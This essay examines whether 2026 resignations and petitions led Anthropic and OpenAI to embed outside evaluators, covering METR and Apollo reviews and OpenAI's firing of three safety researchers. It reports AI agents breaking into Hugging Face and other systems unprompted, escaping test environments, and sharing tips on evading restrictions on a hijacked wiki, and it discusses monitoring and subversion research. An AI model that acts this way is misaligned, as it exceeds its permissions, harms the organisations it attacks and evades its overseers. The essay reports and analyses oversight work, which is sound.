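Five days later he, Turner and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, testified to the New York City Council. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. He said that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Coxon called for transparency and safeguards without setting out a particular audit. The council's proposals were more specific and included third-party approval for AI systems in the city. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were open to some of the council's ideas.

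*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes the council's speaker, Julie Menin, crediting whistleblowers with alerting the world to AI's dangers. Rozen reported for Reuters that Coxon's warnings drew a broader reaction from Congress than earlier statements by lab staff, including from members who seldom join debates on AI. One House Democrat told Solender (2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*) that Congress should "act with urgency".

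MLex's *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* described state and federal lawmakers proposing third-party auditors in August, before Coxon resigned, so he did not put audits back on the agenda. By the time of the New York hearing, AI agents had also broken into the systems of several organisations, including federal agencies. The three former researchers were a small part of that hearing, which lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). The incidents had already made the problem hard to ignore, and former staff probably made lawmakers more willing to act on it.

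By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would run a system of evaluations and could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations, and the MONITOR Act would also require a licence before release. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* covered an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in September. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public use. That is stricter than what Saunders asked for in 2024. The White House has meanwhile told frontier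 developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

The SAFE draft also comes closest to Kokotajlo's second request, because it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve or what resources go into developing them. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he saw about an even chance of AI companies automating their research by the end of 2028.

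## Did the resignations and petitions of 2026 bring evaluators inside the labs?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their labs, which no American law yet requires of frontier labs. Four days earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the two companies were gambling with people's lives. In July, more than a thousand lab employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development. But Anthropic had been moving towards outside testing for months before the resignation, and the petition asked for something else, so staff pressure may not explain the promises, even though the timing suggests it.

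### From the June essay to the petition

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three sooner. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

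Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53, arguing that the risks were too unclear for stricter rules. Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough. His main example was an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown how much frontier AI could threaten computer security.

Evaluators could do much of this testing from outside, so the proposal fell well short of placing them inside Anthropic. It would also have bound Anthropic's competitors, which makes it easier for a chief executive to support. Still, three months before the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive was publicly asking for third parties to test the company's models.

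Evaluators also already had a good deal of access. METR's pilot early in the year had covered internal models at four companies. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product launches.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face without being asked to. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems. The two disclosures came about a week apart. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On July 28 METR published a post about what an outside investigation of such an incident should try to find out and what access investigators might need.

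The petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, dates from the same month. Its 1,171 signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that the leading labs might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development.

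The signatories wanted a government to help create a way to slow the whole industry. They did not ask their employers to admit evaluators, and the statement mentions stronger oversight only as one of the things that extra time would allow. John Schulman, who left OpenAI in 2024 and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, came closer to asking for that in a personal comment, where he said he wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

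The petition is also an odd example of pressure from below, because so many managers signed it. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Staff and executives were asking together for something that none of their companies could do alone. That may have made it easier for employees to sign, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of conflict between staff and management.

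### Coxon's resignation and the two pledges

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced on September 8 that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X.

Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build this kind of AI.

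Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to ensure that AI far more capable than people reliably does what they intend.

Hubinger's reply may have worried Anthropic's managers more than Coxon's resignation did, because a company can hardly dismiss the person it employs to run the relevant research as disaffected, as it can someone who leaves. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit made Hubinger's voice louder, because millions of people were now listening. Fortune reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

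OpenAI also had a bad week, after researchers found that it had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. The agents used the site to share tips on evading restrictions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay with a three-step plan for slowing AI development. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards that limit the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with easy subjects such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whether or not anyone else followed.

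Anthropic committed to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", according to Gyges. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Nolan adds that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

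In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, with models increasingly able to help build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do far more damage. He did not list a resignation among his reasons, though a chief executive might well prefer not to mention one.

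He also conceded a weakness in Anthropic's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed the line as support for her own argument that a long report isn't necessarily complete. METR had faced this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's August report, because it could not look for missing evidence.

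Altman made his matching pledge the same day. By Monday, leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers' models. CBS News noted that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

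### What Anthropic delivered

Six days after the pledge, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, together an average of at least $400 million a year. By comparison, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator.

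Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture wrote a harsh report, it could lose the evaluation work and be embarrassed in front of clients, who might ask why it relies on Claude Code.

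In October Anthropic said that evaluators should know how evaluations can go wrong and should be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. It is hard to say whether Accenture meets these criteria. The firm as a whole could easily do without Anthropic's money, but the team that runs the evaluations may depend on it heavily.

METR is a clearer case. By October 15, less than five weeks after the pledge, six of its staff had started work inside Anthropic with access to internal tools. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions.

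Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. That seems weaker than the September promise of no editorial control, although the two are compatible if Anthropic removes only secrets and leaves METR's judgements alone. In practice, the difference between removing secrets and changing judgements can be small. Anthropic's heavy redactions to the November assessment of AI-driven research left METR's conclusions in place, but readers had to take many of them on trust.

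Amodei had cited bank supervision as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges thinks the comparison fails because Anthropic could make its evaluators leave, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and that ties like those between METR's staff and lab employees would often disqualify an accountant from an audit.

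He is right that METR has no power over Anthropic. But evaluators without power can still be useful if they tell the public something the company would rather not emphasise, as METR's November assessment did. It found that AI was considerably speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the finding alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

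Anthropic also works with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has cautioned that access is not enough unless evaluators have expertise and others can repeat their tests.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI took longer and began by publishing rules. On September 22 it set out four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work, as *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes. Much of the plan depends on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company manages the risks of some activity adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence in a safety case held up and whether the relevant team had followed the safety case's conditions. OpenAI would get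 time to fix any problems before the assessors published them, and could request redactions.

OpenAI said assessors should have enough access to identify risks the company had missed. This is a high standard because a safety case covers the risks its writers thought of, and an assessor who sees only the evidence behind it is unlikely to discover others.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's complaint carries some weight because few people would have been better placed to compare what OpenAI knew with what it published. The company fired three other safety researchers that month, who later said they feared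 it was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study subversion, which means a model secretly working against its developers' attempts to align or control it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

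METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire helps OpenAI's researchers watch and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns.

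Transluce will begin six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests in early December. It will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it refused, information that outsiders seldom get. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, but the two organizations have not agreed on the terms.

The redaction rules are fairly similar across these agreements. In Apollo's version, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

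The rules about employees are more unusual. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI also keeps a list of employees the assessors may talk to. NPR reports that if someone not on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

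Suppose an engineer who is not on the list knows that a monitoring system failed for a week. Under these terms, the engineer can't tell Apollo about the failure in confidence. Someone on the list can, but Apollo must then find the gap in the records or persuade OpenAI to confirm it. Requiring a second source makes sense because employees can be wrong and a published report can do real damage. But having to involve OpenAI will deter the people who are afraid to raise a problem with their employer.

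| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of September 12 | Ongoing employee-like access, with no editorial control over what evaluators publish | Employee-like access |
| Start | METR on site by October 15 | Agreements with four assessors on November 16 |
| Length | Permanent, according to Amodei | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Scope | Models, training and safety practices | A set task for each assessor |
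| Contact with staff | Evaluators are to speak directly to employees | Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before talking to anyone not on an approved list |
| Money | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can seek redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

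Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said interviews with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

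OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims.

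The critics are right that the programme falls short of the pledge. Evaluators can speak only to approved staff and cannot use the company's messaging system, so they are not much like employees, and Transluce itself rejects that description. But the pledge sets a demanding standard, and the programme is a big improvement by any earlier one. In April 2025 METR complained that it had too little time to test a finished OpenAI model. It can now search records of how the company trains a model.

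### What four days can and can't show

Amodei made the pledge four days after Coxon resigned, so the resignation could have been a cause. Suppose he was always going to make the pledge in the ten weeks between mid-July and late September, and that every day was equally likely. The chance of it falling within four days after the resignation would then be 4/70, or about 6%, so coincidence looks unlikely.

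But we chose the resignation after the fact. Several other events would have looked like the trigger if the pledge had followed them closely, including OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's disclosure, the petition and the discovery of the wiki episode. With five such events, and no overlap between the days that follow them, the chance that the pledge would come within four days after at least one of them is

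(5 × 4) / 70 ≈ 0.29.

Such a coincidence is fairly ordinary. Besides, Coxon and Amodei worked at the same company, saw the same acceleration and read about the same incidents, so they might have acted within days of each other even if neither had influenced the other.

The Accenture partnership is better evidence than the dates of the resignation and the pledge. Anthropic announced it ten days after Coxon resigned. Two large companies rarely agree in ten days to invest at least $1 billion each, so they had probably been talking before he left. Anthropic may have brought the announcement forward, since it admitted that many details remained open. Even so, some plan for evaluators inside the company probably already existed on September 8.

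The resignation could still have changed what Anthropic did with that plan. A company drafting a proposal for the whole industry might have decided, after a week of terrible publicity, to commit itself first and immediately, perhaps on more generous terms. An effect within four days is most plausible for the date and wording of the pledge, and least plausible for the decision to admit evaluators at all. Drafts of Amodei's essay from before September 8, or Anthropic's correspondence with METR and Accenture that summer, could settle the question, but outsiders have neither.

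### How the other explanations compare

The content of the pledge matches the Hugging Face incident more closely than it matches the resignation. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Catching the next one would require evaluators who could watch training and internal use, which is what Amodei offered. Apollo had an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the reasoning is sound.

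Coxon's own complaint fits less well, because embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down and a private company that invites them in still decides for itself what to build. The petition fits somewhat better than it first appears. If companies agree to slow down, each will need a way to check that the others have done so, and Amodei called evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". On that view he granted part of what 1,171 lab employees had requested, in an essay whose title echoed the petition's. This is the best argument for staff influence in the episode, but Amodei was one of the 1,171, so we can't tell whether he was responding to his employees or they were supporting something he already wanted.

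Comparing the companies helps a little. Employees of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the petition in July, but the September pledges came at least six weeks later, so the petition alone was evidently not enough to produce them quickly.

Competition with Anthropic is the most convincing explanation for OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it had more reason than anyone to offer embedded evaluators in July or August, but Altman made the pledge only on the day that Anthropic did. Mowshowitz treats it as a response to Amodei, and NPR also mentions Anthropic's programme. Anthropic hopes for this kind of imitation. Amodei has long described his aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety as well as on products. But competition can't explain why Anthropic went first, unless it expected others to follow or hoped to look better than its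 rivals.

Both companies also had reason to expect a law. The FRONTIER Act was already before Congress, and Sanders was proposing a ban that would have hurt them far more than any auditor. A company that admits evaluators early can help write the standards, and OpenAI says it hopes its pilots will shape good practice across the industry. Anthropic wants its competitors to bear the same burden. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, one of which would require embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a law had been a prospect since 2024, so it explains the companies' willingness to admit evaluators better than it explains the timing.

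The White House Accord on Super Intelligence best explains OpenAI's later conduct. Companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording is much weaker than "employee-like access", because an auditor with a narrow task and a short contract would satisfy it. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do. OpenAI therefore delivered something closer to its promise to the government than to its September 12 promise or to what Korbak and other safety researchers wanted.

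The last possible explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which also changes what their staff stand to lose by speaking out. Investors might value a company more highly if credible outsiders had examined it, and a public revolt by researchers is awkward for a company seeking investors. But management might equally want to keep out anyone who could publish bad news during the sale. The coming listing could also have made Anthropic more sensitive to Coxon's warning, in which case it would have added to the effect of staff pressure.

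Events at OpenAI after the pledge fit poorly with any theory that gives staff most of the credit. Robinson left, the company fired three safety researchers, and their complaints reached the national press. If unhappy staff could force a lab to open up, OpenAI's terms should have become more generous between September and November, but they became narrower. The departures may have removed the people who would have pressed hardest for better terms, as Hirschman would have predicted, or Altman may have promised more on a Saturday than his lawyers and security staff could later accept. Neither explanation suggests that management feared losing more employees.

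Early 2027 will be a better test of how long the concessions last. Transluce should finish its six weeks in mid-January, and Apollo's four months will end in the spring. By then Coxon's posts will no longer be news. If OpenAI gives Transluce the broader access they have discussed, and no further public resignation has prompted it, then OpenAI has its own reasons for wanting evaluators. If the access lapses, the September pledge will look more like a response to short-term pressure.

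## Do outside evaluators give internal safety teams more influence?

By the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI alongside the labs' safety staff. If the evaluators' presence makes managers listen to safety staff, those staff have a reason of their own to ask for outside evaluators. There is good evidence that outside reviews change what a company looks for and publishes, but much less that they change who wins arguments inside it. OpenAI also fired the employee who had been its technical contact for METR.

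### Four ways an evaluator could help

Managers who hear warnings from the same team before every launch may learn to discount them, as Hirschman's American officials did with colleagues who opposed the Vietnam War. A separate objection from outside is harder to dismiss. Suppose one launch in ten has a serious problem. The safety team objects to 80% of the launches that have one and 40% of those that don't, while an outside evaluator objects to 60% and 10%. If only the team has been heard, its objection should lead a manager to put the chance of a problem at 18%. If the evaluator independently objects too, the chance rises to 57%:

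(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.57.

If the evaluator only repeats what the safety team told it, the figure stays at 18%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an evaluator helps the team most by forming its own view.

Companies seem to act on outside findings. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks testing a lab's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another worked at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though METR has not verified this. The best evidence that evaluators give staff more influence would be a lab ignoring a problem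 when its own staff raised it and then acting when an evaluator said the same thing, but there is no public example of this.

A scheduled evaluation also makes a company set aside time and gather documents for questions it might otherwise put off. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

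Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth incident themselves because they had to prepare for METR. Having to prepare for an outside evaluator is useful to a safety team that can't otherwise persuade anyone to fund a tedious search. It also takes up the team's time, since its members usually have to answer the evaluator's questions.

A company can also refuse to hand over the documents. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Such a check could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, when the company had publicly promised the team 20% of its compute but there was no agreed way to measure that share.

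A published review can help staff later by setting a standard. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an independent one by METR. An employee who thinks a later report has had too little review can now point to these reviews.

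No public record shows a lab employee using an evaluator's report in this way. In the nearest example, the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 reminded the company of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. But they had already lost their jobs, and they cited that promise rather than an evaluator's findings.

Finally, outsiders may be able to say things that employees can't. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, and whistleblower laws protect only certain disclosures to certain recipients. An evaluator has usually signed an agreement too, but is expected to publish something under it. The best example is in METR's reviews of Anthropic.

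### METR's reviews of Anthropic

For its first review, in October 2025, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, as well as the internal team's review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how both the report and the internal review changed during the process. METR said at the time that its methods would not have held up against a company trying to game the review.

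The next report concerned the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. METR reviewed a version from February 11, 2026, and a revised one from March 3. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revised version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR a draft review by its internal stress-testing team and five passages it was withholding from the public. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

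METR's access to the internal team's draft probably matters more to that team than any of METR's own findings. Managers who know that an outsider will read the team's criticisms can't quietly leave them out of the final report. The team could also become more guarded, because it knows that someone outside the company will read its draft.

METR was much more critical in May. It agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research, but wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before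 it could fully automate it.

METR noted in its updated review that Anthropic's report drew heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey data, only some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

By August, Anthropic had changed both its threshold for the automation of AI research and its procedures for reviewing risk reports. METR's criticism may have contributed, but AI was also advancing quickly that summer, which gave the company its own reasons to revise the threshold.

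METR had its deepest access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The work began almost four weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access to internal data unprecedented.

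METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

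METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

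The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out a doubt that people inside Anthropic had written down. An employee who revealed that doubt on their own would probably have broken a confidentiality agreement, whereas METR could discuss it in a published review. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's comparison and evidently allowed it, so METR was speaking with the company's permission.

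METR and Anthropic also disagreed about a formal threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

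METR's conclusion is more persuasive because its staff had not expected it. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Managers who suspect a safety team of exaggerating danger can't easily say the same of evaluators who expected to find very little.

METR published a table describing the evidence Anthropic had made it leave out, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible research bottlenecks. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

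Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the filing for its planned share sale, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Anthropic thereby avoided conceding that METR was right about July. The timing suggests that the review had some effect, because a company selling shares would not want to publish a claim that its own evaluator had just disputed. But Anthropic's staff had supplied much of the evidence and may have reached the same conclusion without METR. Internal drafts from October could show whether METR's view settled an internal debate or came when that debate was nearly over.

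### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

OpenAI may have dismissed a researcher because he worked closely with an evaluator, although the company denies that this was the reason. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out. He was also the technical contact for METR when OpenAI brought it in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni studied misalignment and took part in the same investigation. Wang co-led the programme that wrote OpenAI's safety cases and coined the sense of "pacing" later used in the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. All three say 394 OpenAI employees signed that petition, which would be about a third of all signatories.

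OpenAI first said that the three fired safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they answer several allegations, some of which they had heard only as rumours.

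| Subject | Source of the allegation | The researchers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| A leak to The Information about model designs that are harder to monitor | Rumours | None of them was the source, and the article harmed their own work |
| Korbak's communication with METR | OpenAI, in conversation, according to Korbak | He tried to follow policies that the company was still developing, and the investigation needed close contact |
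| Balesni's discussions with people outside the company | No specific public allegation | He coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | OpenAI, according to Wang | She had permission for recruiting and had asked IT to remove the access; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
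| Sharing of a board-level memo | Rumours | Nobody raised it with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake |

OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

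Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both could be partly true. The researchers deny acting outside their jobs, but they say the rules for the Hugging Face investigation kept changing while it was under way. If so, an employee could have shared something in good faith that the company later decided was too sensitive. If the rules were as clear as OpenAI says, it could describe the breaches in general terms without revealing secrets.

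Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They feared it would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR or narrow the auditors' access. They also asked the company not to proceed with developments that made its models harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called monitorability "fragile" and said it was getting worse.

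Third, they asked OpenAI to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts. They wanted it to publicly reaffirm that culture and set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

Their worst fears about METR did not come true. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though the assessors got far less access than Altman had promised. The November agreements also gave staff clearer rules for dealing with some assessors, but those rules were restrictive and included a list of approved employees. When a rule clearly forbids talking to an evaluator, staff no longer have to guess whether they may, but the rule does not restore the culture they wanted.

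They worry most about a possible chilling effect. In their view, if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone still at OpenAI has to guess what is safe. Forlini quotes Wang as saying more bluntly that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

Staff may become more cautious even if OpenAI was right to fire the three, because they react to what they believe happened. An engineer who knows only that the company dismissed METR's contact person has good reason to keep the next conversation with METR short. Evaluators would then learn less, and so would OpenAI's managers if staff were also guarded with them. It is not publicly known whether this has happened. Korbak and colleagues say they worry about their former colleagues, but they cite no survey or count of staff who have gone quiet. The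 number of employees who agree to speak to the assessors would be useful evidence.

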